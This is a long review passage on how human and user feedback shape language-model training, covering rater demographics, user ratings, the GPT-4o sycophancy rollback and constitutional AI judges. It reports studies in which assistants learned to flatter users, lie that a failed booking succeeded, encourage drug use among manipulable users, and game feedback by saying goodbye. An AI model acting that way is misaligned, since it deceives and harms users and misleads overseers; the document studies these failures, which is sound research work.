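Measuring such differences requires people from each group to judge the same items. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 Americans each judge the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" made the conversation unsafe. The researchers dropped 19 raters for poor work. Of the remaining ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and the rest "unsure".

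Some racial groups agreed more among themselves than others did, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard reliability index, while white raters agreed most by the number who chose the most popular answer. Neither result shows that the groups held different standards, because showing that also requires measuring agreement between groups.

The groups were small, from 13 multiracial raters to 25 white ones. With 25 people in each of two groups, the difference between them on a single conversation has a standard error of up to 14 points. Averaging over 350 conversations reduces this error, but the same few people rated all of them, so one person's rating habits can still be mistaken for the group's.

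The check for poor work also changed the makeup of the pool. Of the 19 people dropped, 14 were men and none was Latino. With so few people, this could be chance, but a developer that filters for quality should check whom it removes.

The clearest split in DICES was between the crowd and Google's own safety experts. Although the crowd was recruited to be balanced, its majority verdict differed from the expert label on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30%, and the reverse happened on 4%. This suggests that the experts, whose job includes writing the guidelines that raters follow, apply a stricter standard.

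### Evidence that background matters little

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with 550 raters in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*. They turned items from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, a manager afraid of layoffs must decide whether to admit that fear to an equally frightened team. Ten raters judged which action was better in each dilemma, and the researchers calculated how often each group favored the action that expressed a given trait.

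| Trait | England | United States | Other countries | Range across four age groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 46% | 48–51% |
| Emotion regulation | 50% | 46% | 48% | 46–51% |
| Empathy | 42% | 42% | 42% | 41–47% |
| Impulsiveness | 43% | 41% | 43% | 41–43% |

Taubenfeld and colleagues concluded that support for the traits was consistent across groups. The widest gap was six points, on empathy, between people aged 18 to 34 and those aged 45 to 54.

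That is a fair reading for tendencies averaged over many situations, but the averages can hide disagreement about particular dilemmas. If one group favored the empathetic action in half of the situations and another group favored it only in the other half, both would score 50% without ever agreeing. Any groups that recognized the intended answers would also have similar averages, because the researchers asked a language model to make some dilemmas favor the trait, some oppose it and some stay ambiguous. Comparing groups dilemma by dilemma would be a better test.

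The study is good evidence that English and American adults of different ages have similar overall views on when to be assertive or cautious. But people from outside England and the United States supplied only about 7% of the ratings, so it offers little evidence about countries whose norms differ more.

Attempts to predict individual ratings also suggest that knowing raters' backgrounds helps little. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which fine-tuned language models to predict how particular people would judge a text, found no relevant association between raters' backgrounds and their labels. Some earlier work had found that demographic details improved predictions, but it had not tested whether knowing which person gave each rating would help as much. Someone's age, religion, job and region can together nearly identify them, so a model given these details may learn one person's habits rather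 than a group's. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) describes an earlier system that improved on predictions from text alone but gained nothing from demographics.

These results conflict with PRISM and DICES less than they seem to. Two groups can differ by 20 points even when group membership only weakly predicts an individual's judgments, as the 4% figure shows. But the results are evidence against treating a rater as a spokesperson for a demographic group.

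### Which judgments should depend on background

PRISM's participants largely agreed that a language model should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, and those ratings varied much more. People who agree that factual accuracy matters may still disagree about which answer is more accurate.

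Background should matter most where the right answer depends on how people are affected or on what they believe. Whether a joke demeans a group depends partly on how its members take it. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier research in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged toxicity differently from other people. Questions of politics and manners are similar. A reply that seems pleasantly direct in one country may be rude in another.

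Filipino and American raters should agree on whether a sum is correct or whether a reply has the three paragraphs a user asked for. If groups differ on such tasks, the likely reasons are skill, language or care, and the remedy is training or a better tool rather than a more representative pool of raters.

Many requests mix the two. In its guideline for InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters not to assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the US president. A rater who did would mark a correct answer as wrong. In the ibuprofen example, the chemistry is the same everywhere, but the advice to ask a pharmacist is more useful where a pharmacist is easy to reach.

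González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that raters' backgrounds matter even for apparently factual subjects. Their example is primatology, where researchers explained social hierarchies mainly through the behavior of males until more women entered the field and noticed the active role of females. They conclude that developers should combine feedback from people with distinct perspectives, and that no single rater needs to be balanced. The example supports them on questions where people must decide what deserves attention, but it gives no reason to expect different groups to disagree about arithmetic. Their argument is philosophical, and they did not test whether a more varied pool of raters produces a better model.

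### How many people must judge each item

A dataset with one rater per comparison can't show disagreement, and three raters per comparison are often too few to reveal it. If 70% of people prefer answer A, three raters chosen at random will all agree 37% of the time, while ten will all agree only 3% of the time.

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Google researchers Korn and Welty (2026) studied how to allocate a fixed number of ratings. They built a simulator from real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related posts, including the DICES dataset. They used it to compare two models thousands of times, with 100 to 50,000 items and one to 500 raters per item, to see which combinations reliably detected a difference between the models.

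The best balance between the number of items and the number of raters per item depends on what the developer wants to measure. Adding items is generally better than adding raters for finding out how often a model matches the majority verdict. Comparing the model with the full range of opinion takes more raters on each item, often more than ten, whereas most researchers use between one and five. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough with the right balance, but even more ratings could give unreliable results without it.

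Korn and Welty were studying evaluation, but preference training usually follows the first design. When most comparisons have a single rater, as they did for InstructGPT, nobody can tell afterward whether disagreement over a kind of answer reflected the raters' ages or only individual differences.

Comparing groups costs even more, because ten raters may include only one or two from each group. The DICES design called for ten raters in each of twelve combinations of age and race, or about 120 in total. Few developers would pay for that many raters on every comparison, but they could for a sample of sensitive ones.

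### Opinions in the finished model

A model's answers to opinion polls might show whether it has picked up its raters' opinions. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's American polls to nine models made by OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They compared the probability a model gave each answer with the share of Americans who chose it. Their score is 1 if the two match exactly and falls as the model's answers move further from the public's on the answer scale, for example from "a great deal" to "not at all".

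The table compares davinci, a GPT-3 model without preference training, and text-davinci-003, a later model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback.

| Americans compared | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
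| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

Tuning changed the model's closest match from moderates to liberals and from poorer people to richer ones. But the tuned model also matches every group in the table less closely than before, and for most groups this drop is larger than the difference between how closely it matches liberals and the very conservative (0.060).

Much of the drop probably comes from the model's greater certainty rather than from new opinions. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put over 99% of its probability on one answer. If a group splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always gives the majority's answer scores 0.6, while a model that answers at random scores 0.9. Preference training with a low beta would probably exaggerate majorities in this way. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the model with each group's most common answers, its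 answers were close to those of liberals and moderates. It expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, a higher rate than among Democrats.

Newer models still give much more uniform answers than people. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested 25 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, on their dilemmas. When human raters split about evenly, a typical model gave the same advice in over 90% of its repeated answers. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. The researchers told the models to commit to one action, so the results show how models behave when a user insists on a recommendation.

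Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled InstructGPT's raters, who were mostly young and had degrees. They did not conclude that the raters had caused the match, because OpenAI had not published the data or the raters behind its commercial models. There are other reasons to doubt that the raters caused it. Only three of the raters who gave a nationality were American, and graduates in other countries may not share American graduates' politics. AI21's feedback-tuned model showed much the same pattern as models without such tuning. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly, including those that no rater had influenced, so the lack of older raters can't be the whole explanation. Pretraining text, the answers that raters wrote for the model to imitate, and the guideline could all have shaped a tuned model's opinions.

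Examining reward models directly gets closer to the raters. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) had seven public reward models score every possible answer to poll questions and converted the scores into percentages. The overall match with people's answers depended far more on the reward model than on the demographic group. On questions from PRISM, the match with all participants ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models. The order of the groups was still fairly consistent, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. The education result is the opposite of what Santurkar and colleagues found for OpenAI's tuned models.

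The disagreement may come partly from the method. A reward model that gives similar scores to every answer will look like an evenly divided population, so it will match any group whose members are divided. Yang's ranking could therefore reflect which groups are most divided as well as whose opinions the models reward. Either way, the ranking does not support the idea that reward models in general share the views of young graduates.

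### Training on one group at a time

The direct test is to train on different groups' judgments and compare the results. One method, described in *PAFO* (2026), is to train a reward model on everyone's choices and then train copies of it further on each minority group's choices. The second step is there because a reward model trained on mixed data tends to learn the majority's preferences. Suppose 80% of a pool chooses answer A over answer B 70% of the time, and the remaining 20% chooses B 70% of the time. Raters across the pool then choose A 62% of the time, and with beta at 0.1 the tuned model favors A by about 134 to 1. The minority will almost never see the answer that most of its members prefer. The method requires a group label for every rater, which most public datasets lack.

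*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* uses PRISM, which has such labels, to compare training on the full pool of raters, on a subset that represents the United States, and on panels chosen by sortition, a lottery designed to make a panel mirror a population. Any comparison of this kind is difficult because each pool supplies different data, which can change how far training moves the model even when the number of training steps is the same. PRISM's participants also wrote their own prompts, so changing the raters changes the questions and answers as well as the judgments.

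A cleaner experiment would have every group judge the same pairs of answers under the same guideline, then train a model on each group's choices, with the same starting model and the same number of choices. OpenAI's test of InstructGPT's reward models on raters left out of training came close to this design, but it did not sort the raters by background. Researchers would also need to train two models on random halves of a single group to see how much they differ by chance. Only a larger difference between groups could be attributed to background.

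## What users' own feedback shows in deployed systems

A rater who judges the ibuprofen answers doesn't know how much pain the user is in or how many doses they have already taken, and never learns whether the advice worked, which the user finds out over the next few hours. Hiring raters of the same age or nationality as the user wouldn't supply any of this information.

Developers can collect users' feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer, and they can study what users type next. Both sources have proved useful but unreliable, partly because users lack information too.

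### What a transcript leaves out

For *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), researchers read messages that programmers had sent to a coding assistant and labeled only whether the programmer seemed satisfied with the previous answer. They wrote that judging whether the answer was correct would have been "extremely challenging" without fully understanding the programmer's intent and task. If they still could not judge satisfaction after about three minutes with the surrounding conversation, they marked the message "Cannot Judge".

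*PersonaCUABench* (2026) compared judges who knew different amounts about the same work. AI agents carried out computer tasks for simulated users, each played by a language model that knew the full need behind the request. Two people who had not seen the original task scored 990 results from the dialogue, the final answer, and the titles and addresses of the open browser tabs. An LLM judge (a language model that rates outputs in place of a person) also scored results as an outside observer. The two people's scores agreed more with the LLM judge's scores than with the simulated users' scores, but the simulated users' scores better separated successful results from failed ones. Knowing the need seems to have mattered more here than being human, though real users may not know their own needs as exactly as simulated ones do.

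Outsiders can also mistake a pleasant conversation for a successful one. In *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated customer-service conversations from a benchmark in which a program checks whether the assistant completed the task. Of the conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed the check. About the same share of all the conversations failed, so a good rating was no sign of success. A customer whose refund never arrives would eventually notice, but perhaps only after giving the conversation a good rating.

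Outsiders also often disagree about what a user would like. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two people read each of 175 pairs of dialogues and guessed which system the user would find more satisfying, leaving aside whether it completed the task. They agreed on 47.4% of the pairs, and on 65.1% of those where neither called a tie. When they disagreed, at least one of them must have guessed wrong. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) gives a likely reason for such difficulty with personalized prompts: raters must keep track of one user's requirements and judge for someone whose tastes they may not share.

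### The same conversation from inside and outside

The most direct way to test the gap is to have the person who wrote the prompts and an outside rater judge the same answers. Such tests are rare. Kumar and colleagues included one for replies meant to comfort someone, and Numaya, Moriya and colleagues (2025) ran another with chatbots in *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset*.

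Numaya and colleagues hired crowdworkers to hold conversations of about ten turns with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. In one setting the workers described an emotional experience of their own, and in the other they asked about a randomly assigned topic, such as the piano. They then scored the conversation from 1 to 5 on several qualities. For 96 of the conversations, three other workers read the transcript and answered the same questions as if they had been the user. The table gives the rank correlation between the user's score and the outsiders' average, where 1 means both ranked the conversations in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

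| Quality | Emotional experience | Assigned topic |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Consistency | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Similarity of the chatbot's style to the user's | −0.28 | 0.01 |
| Empathy or engagingness | 0.27 | 0.14 |

Only the 0.35 is statistically significant. One user, who was excited about moving out west, gave their conversation with the chatbot the lowest possible preference score, while the outsiders' average was 3.67.

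Style accounts for part of the difference. Users liked a conversation more when they felt that the chatbot talked like them, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.67 in the two settings, but outsiders judged that similarity differently. In a conversation about taxes, the user began formally and the chatbot replied with "Ah" and "huh". The user later became more casual and rated the similarity 2, but the outsiders rated it 4, 4 and 5. Numaya and colleagues suggest that the user felt the effort of adjusting, while the outsiders noticed that the two styles had converged.

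Low correlations don't prove that users and outsiders hold different standards, because the outsiders also disagreed with one another. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was below 0.25 for every quality. At an alpha of 0.25, the average of three outsiders would correlate at about 0.71 with the average of a very large panel. Even users who shared that panel's view exactly would not be expected to correlate more strongly with the three outsiders. At an alpha of 0.05, the limit would be about 0.37, and noise alone could explain most of the results in the table. The 68% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that users' scores vary as well. With about 50 conversations in each setting, sampling error could move a correlation by roughly 0.25 in either direction.

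The users in this study were paid to talk and were not trying to get a task done. The experiment therefore shows more about how taking part in a conversation differs from watching one than about how people who need an answer differ from raters.

When outsiders judge a user's experience, they may rely on stock phrases and general impressions. In the customer-service conversations of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), observers often marked gratitude that participants had not reported feeling, possibly because of phrases such as "thank you". *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions people said they had expressed in their posts with outside readers' labels, and found agreement (kappa) between 0 and 0.45. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026), Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues found that when outsiders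 scored transcripts for qualities such as trust and rapport, many of the scores reflected a single judgment of overall quality.

### What people type next

Users often correct an assistant in their next message, without being asked for feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) looked for such corrections in two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. WildChat users had free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs, and mostly used the models for everyday tasks. The LMSYS conversations come from Chatbot Arena, later known as LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models without knowing their names.

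In the later turns of a conversation, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Praise was rare, and its meaning depended on who gave it. In WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were the best written on average, perhaps because users were thanking the model for handling a demanding request. In the Arena data, they were the worst written, and many came from people trying to get the model to break its safety rules, who praised it to encourage it to continue. A developer that trained on all praised answers would therefore reward some of the model's worst behavior.

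Arena visitors come mainly to test models. Their conversations are shorter than WildChat's and contain more edge cases and ill-defined tasks. Voters write their own prompts, so they know what they meant, but they may have no use for the answers. The paid raters who made up their own requests for Anthropic's assistant were in a similar position.

Collecting feedback from conversations also introduces errors. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that Liu and colleagues had identified by hand in full conversations, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback. To test whether the content of complaints was useful, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite criticized answers, either using the user's complaint or from scratch. A reward model preferred the version informed by the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, and 19% when it was given only the original request.

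Training on the rewritten answers had mixed results. When the complaints were included in one small model's training on WildChat conversations, its score rose from 5.8 to 6.3 on MT-Bench, which has short questions, but fell from 52 to 32 on WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear, and that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

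Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, blame the evaluation method instead. They took answers to 500 difficult requests and made four faulty versions of each, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to repair the answers, with or without a simulated user's complaint. The larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it, while the smaller one fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without. When the larger model fixed an error only with the complaint's help, an LLM judge preferred the corrected version just 54.6% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the smaller model.

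On 1,000 complaints from real conversations, the larger model resolved 89% when it had the complaint and 70% when it did not. But when only one of the two answers resolved the problem, the judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time. Like an outside rater, the judge saw the question and both answers but not what had bothered the user.

The results from real conversations deserve less confidence than those from planted errors. Another language model judged whether each answer had resolved the complaint, and its agreement with a person's verdicts had a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. Judging answers by whether they dealt with the complaint also favors a model that has read it.

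About half of the real complaints were left out of the experiment because a model classified them as not applying to other people asking the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given good feedback about what they want. But if a developer trains on it as a correction, everyone else may start to get vegan recipes. Some of what researchers call noise in user feedback therefore reflects real individual preferences.

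### Training on hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained an assistant partly on users' reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. The researchers built a reward model that predicts whether an answer will receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a message. They combined it with two reward models trained on hired raters' judgments, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They then released three versions of the assistant to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts for each.

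| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to leave a heart when a conversation ends warmly, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The versions trained on this feedback became more cheerful, asked about half as many follow-up questions and tended to close conversations. The version with the highest weight on hearts had learned to produce a sign of past approval instead of what had earned it, and it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish.

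Han and colleagues attribute the fall in the helpfulness score mainly to having to optimize for several goals at once. Because the score comes from a model of raters' choices, the fall could also mean that users and raters want different things, but they found that hearts and helpfulness usually went together. They saw a clearer conflict between hearts and safety, since people seldom put a heart on a refusal even when refusing is right.

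Few users click, which limits what any of these results can show. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the 28% rise means 280 extra hearts per million answers. Answers without a heart may have pleased or annoyed people who never click. Hearts were also concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so the reward model learned most from people using the assistant for those purposes.

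Differences in how often users click can distort a comparison between answers. Suppose 50% of users like the confident answer about ibuprofen and 60% like the cautious one. Of the users who like the answer they see, one in 200 clicks the heart on the confident answer and one in 1,000 on the cautious answer. If each answer were shown to 10,000 users, the confident one would get 25 hearts and the cautious one 6. Training on hearts would favor the less popular answer by about four to one.

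Meta chose hearts partly because people whose early conversations contained more of them were more likely to return the following week. This is a correlation, and people may return to a product for reasons they would not endorse. Outsiders can check little of this because the company holds the conversations, and Han and colleagues redacted how often hearts appeared when they compared past versions of the model.

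### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which the company considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

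The combined model did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. People seemed to like it. But such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so OpenAI had trained the model partly on the same kind of signal it then used to check the result.

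Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new model before launch, reported that the updated model's behavior felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, but models did not have to pass a test for it before release. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favorable numbers, and it launched the update because the users who had tried it liked it. It later described this as the wrong call.

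The released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded the behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

In its first explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It was more cautious about the cause in its longer account of May 2. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Memory had made the effect worse in some cases. The company called this an early assessment, and neither post reports the effect of removing the thumbs signal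 alone. The rollback is therefore strong evidence that users' approval failed to reveal the problem, but weaker evidence that training on their approval caused it.

The two posts also leave it somewhat unclear how new the signal was. The first lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models, while the second describes an additional reward introduced with this update. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who had worked on InstructGPT, thought this was the first time OpenAI had used the signal. In a comment quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, he called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

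The people who tried the update were the model's intended users, judging answers to their own questions, so the failure did not come from a mismatch between raters and users. A thumbs-up rates one answer at one moment, and a person can enjoy being told that a plan is brilliant without wanting an adviser who calls every plan brilliant. The testers who felt uneasy were employees, not users or contractors, and their reaction was closer than the users' ratings to what OpenAI endorsed a week later. In response, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to block a launch over a model's behavior even if the A/B tests looked good.

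### Approval before the consequences

Data from Anthropic's Claude suggest that the problem is wider than one update. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations with the potential to disempower users, for example by leaving them with a distorted view of reality, and compared their share of thumbs-up ratings with the share across all rated conversations. Users tended to rate these conversations favorably, at least in the short term. The paper also examined transcripts with signs that a user had adopted a false belief because of the assistant. It concluded from the ratings that this can happen without the user's awareness, in which case the user has no reason to click thumbs-down.

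Users' expectations of a model also affect how they rate it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 participants each use one of six models and found that evaluations reflected people's expectations more than the model's performance. Someone who believes they are using a company's flagship may rate it as more useful and intelligent than someone who believes the same model is old and weak. A developer that compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before and after a well-publicized launch would partly be measuring the effect of the publicity on users' expectations.

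In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what a model might learn if training on such approval continued for many rounds. Language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down reactions. In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users reacted badly to news of the error, and the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. An outside rater with access to the tool's output could have caught the lie.

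In another setting, users told the assistant about urges such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made only some of these users "gameable", meaning they would approve of harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the assistant learned to recognize them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%.

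Averages can easily miss this behavior. The trained models scored about the same as before on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the behavior, even when that data made up as much as three-quarters of the training mix. Using an LLM judge to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about the ticket, but the assistant learned to talk the user out of the trip instead.

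The experiments used only simulated users, who reacted according to rules the researchers wrote. They therefore show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues concede that the feedback in some settings was unrealistic, but argue that a small minority of real people probably react similarly.

They also see one advantage in hired raters. A model normally has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages, however, can reveal that the person is lonely or easily persuaded. Anthropic's 2022 raters were an exception among hired raters, because their messages in their own conversations could give the model clues about how to please them.

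## When written rules and AI judges replace raters

Hired raters often lack the context to judge an answer, and users may approve of answers that harm them. A developer can instead write rules describing what it wants and have a language model use them to choose between answers. People then judge far fewer answers, but they still write the rules and decide how much to trust the model that applies them.

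Anthropic tested this approach at the end of 2022 in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers using a list of rules, which they called a constitution, without asking anyone which answers were harmful.

### From sixteen principles to a score

The first stage used prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of them, and a language model produced another 140,335 by imitating examples. An assistant that Anthropic had trained only for helpfulness, using raters' choices, answered each prompt. It then followed one instruction to criticize its answer, for example for being dangerous or illegal, and another to rewrite it. It did this four times per prompt, each time with instructions drawn at random from a set of 16. The researchers trained a new model to imitate the rewritten answers, along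 with helpful answers to ordinary requests.

In the second stage, a model replaced the raters. The newly trained assistant gave two answers, A and B, to a prompt. A "feedback model" received the conversation, both answers and one of 16 principles for choosing between them, and the probabilities it assigned to A and B became the label. If it assigned 70% to A, the reward model learned a score gap of about 0.85, the same gap it would learn from a hundred raters who split 70 to 30. Reinforcement learning then worked as it does with human choices.

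The researchers made several decisions that the principles did not settle. They wrote the principles, in what they called an ad hoc way, and wrote the worked examples included before each question to the feedback model. They also decided how much weight its verdicts should have. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually gave one answer a probability close to 100%, and the resulting assistant gave more extreme responses, so the researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A verdict of 99% would have trained the reward model to score the two answers about 4.6 apart, but the limit reduced that gap to 0.41.

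People also checked the results. To test whether models could judge answers, the researchers used 438 comparisons in which they had chosen the better answer themselves. Crowdworkers then compared finished versions of the assistants. Some versions trained for too long had become harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative prompts. Someone had to notice this and reword the principles or choose another version. A developer that uses crowdworkers' comparisons to decide what to release is relying on raters again.

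### Scoring one request at a time

A rubric is a list of things that a good answer to a particular request should include or avoid, with points for each. An LLM judge checks an answer against every item, and the total becomes the reward.

A pharmacist might write a rubric for the ibuprofen question that gives 4 points for a clear yes or no, 3 for explaining that the answer depends on the tablets, and 2 for mentioning the kidneys. The confident answer gets 4 points and the hedged one gets 5. If the pharmacist raises the first item to 6 points, the confident answer wins 6 to 5. The person who sets the points can therefore decide which answer the model learns to give without comparing the two.

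The judge also has some influence on the score. The hedged answer begins "Often yes", and the rubric does not specify whether that counts as a clear yes. If the judge counts it as one, the hedged answer gets all 9 points under the original rubric.

With a rubric, an AI judge can apply an expert's knowledge to many more answers than the expert could read. Someone still has to check the judge's marks and choose which version of the model to release. A developer can also have a language model draft the rubrics, which leaves the expert with less to decide unless the expert reviews them.

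### How much of the feedback comes from AI

Bai and colleagues trained their reward model on 182,831 comparisons labeled by AI and 135,296 labeled by people, so AI supplied about 57% of the labels. All the human labels concerned helpfulness. A follow-up from Anthropic, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), used 97,706 comparisons labeled by AI and the same number labeled by people for some of its reward models.

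Kundu and colleagues also trained an assistant only on labels from an AI judge, whose principle was roughly to choose what was best for humanity. The assistant became less helpful as training continued, and eventually evasive. Adding the human comparisons prevented this. That doesn't prove that only people can judge helpfulness, because the AI judge was assessing the good of humanity instead.

These proportions describe research models from 2022 and 2023, and the assistants that companies sell in 2026 may have a very different mix. A single percentage would also be hard to interpret unless the developer explained what it had counted. If a pharmacist writes one rubric and a model uses it to score 10,000 answers, the developer could report 10,000 AI labels or one piece of human feedback. Even in ordinary RLHF, a reward model supplies every score in the last stage. A useful disclosure would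 therefore give separate figures for who wrote the criteria, who applied them and who checked the results.

### Does judgment return to the developer?

These methods arguably return judgment to the developer, because the developer writes the rules. It can change a rule in minutes and have a model relabel the data, although retraining takes longer. Bai and colleagues gave this faster revision as one reason for developing their method.

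The Anthropic researchers' experience with evasive answers shows the advantage. Raters for the company's earlier assistant had rewarded refusals that avoided the subject. The researchers later told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained the objection, but only in new tests of finished models. The old choices remained in the human data and probably still taught reward models to favor evasion. When the assistant trained on AI labels became too accusatory, the researchers rewrote the principles, and its behavior seemed to improve.

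*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the public can read and debate a constitution more easily than a mass of crowdworkers' choices. That is true of the text, but readers still cannot tell from it how the judge will apply a rule in a particular case.

The rules themselves are open to interpretation. Under one of the 2022 principles, the AI judge had to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Such a person might reassure someone about an occasional dose of ibuprofen or send them to a pharmacist, so the principle doesn't determine which answer to prefer. Kundu and colleagues saw a potentially huge problem in leaving the AI to interpret their own one-line principle. They expected the interpretation to depend on culture, language and era, and presumed that it came from pretraining text.

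Earlier raters may also influence how an AI judge interprets written rules. Bai and colleagues used a feedback model without preference training for most of their labels. But for the version that reasoned step by step, they used the helpful assistant, which had learned from raters' choices. Those raters had judged helpfulness, and their habits could now affect which answers counted as harmless. OpenAI acknowledges a similar influence in *Collective alignment* (2025), where it built a judge to apply its Model Spec. The judge's earlier training on data related to human preferences probably affects how it interprets the rules.

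None of these sources measured how large the influence is. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely a model trained on a constitution follows its specific principles. To isolate the raters' influence, researchers could train two copies of one pretrained model on different raters' choices and have both apply the same rule to the same answers. If their verdicts differed by more than those of two copies trained on the same raters, the extra difference would come from the raters.

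The argument that judgment returns to the developer is therefore strongest for specific rules. A rule that penalizes broken web links leaves little to interpret, and a judge that follows it extends the developer's judgment, as Coyne says some raters do. With a rule such as "do what's best for humanity", the developer leaves most of the decision to the judge. Kundu and colleagues likewise found that detailed principles gave them finer control over specific harms.

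### Which humans the judge agrees with

Developers often check an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Jha tested whether the agreement rate depends on which people the judge is compared with, using MultiPref, the dataset in which both crowdworkers and screened experts judged the same comparisons. The judges were three models that anyone can download, two Qwen models from Alibaba and one Gemma model from Google. Each model judged 2,500 comparisons twice, once with the answers in each order, on the same five-point scale that the people used.

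The first three columns of figures cover only comparisons on which the judge kept its verdict when the answers changed places.

| Judge | Agreed with experts | Agreed with crowdworkers | Gap in points | Gap on all comparisons | Reversed when answers swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 | 2.6 | 44.6% |
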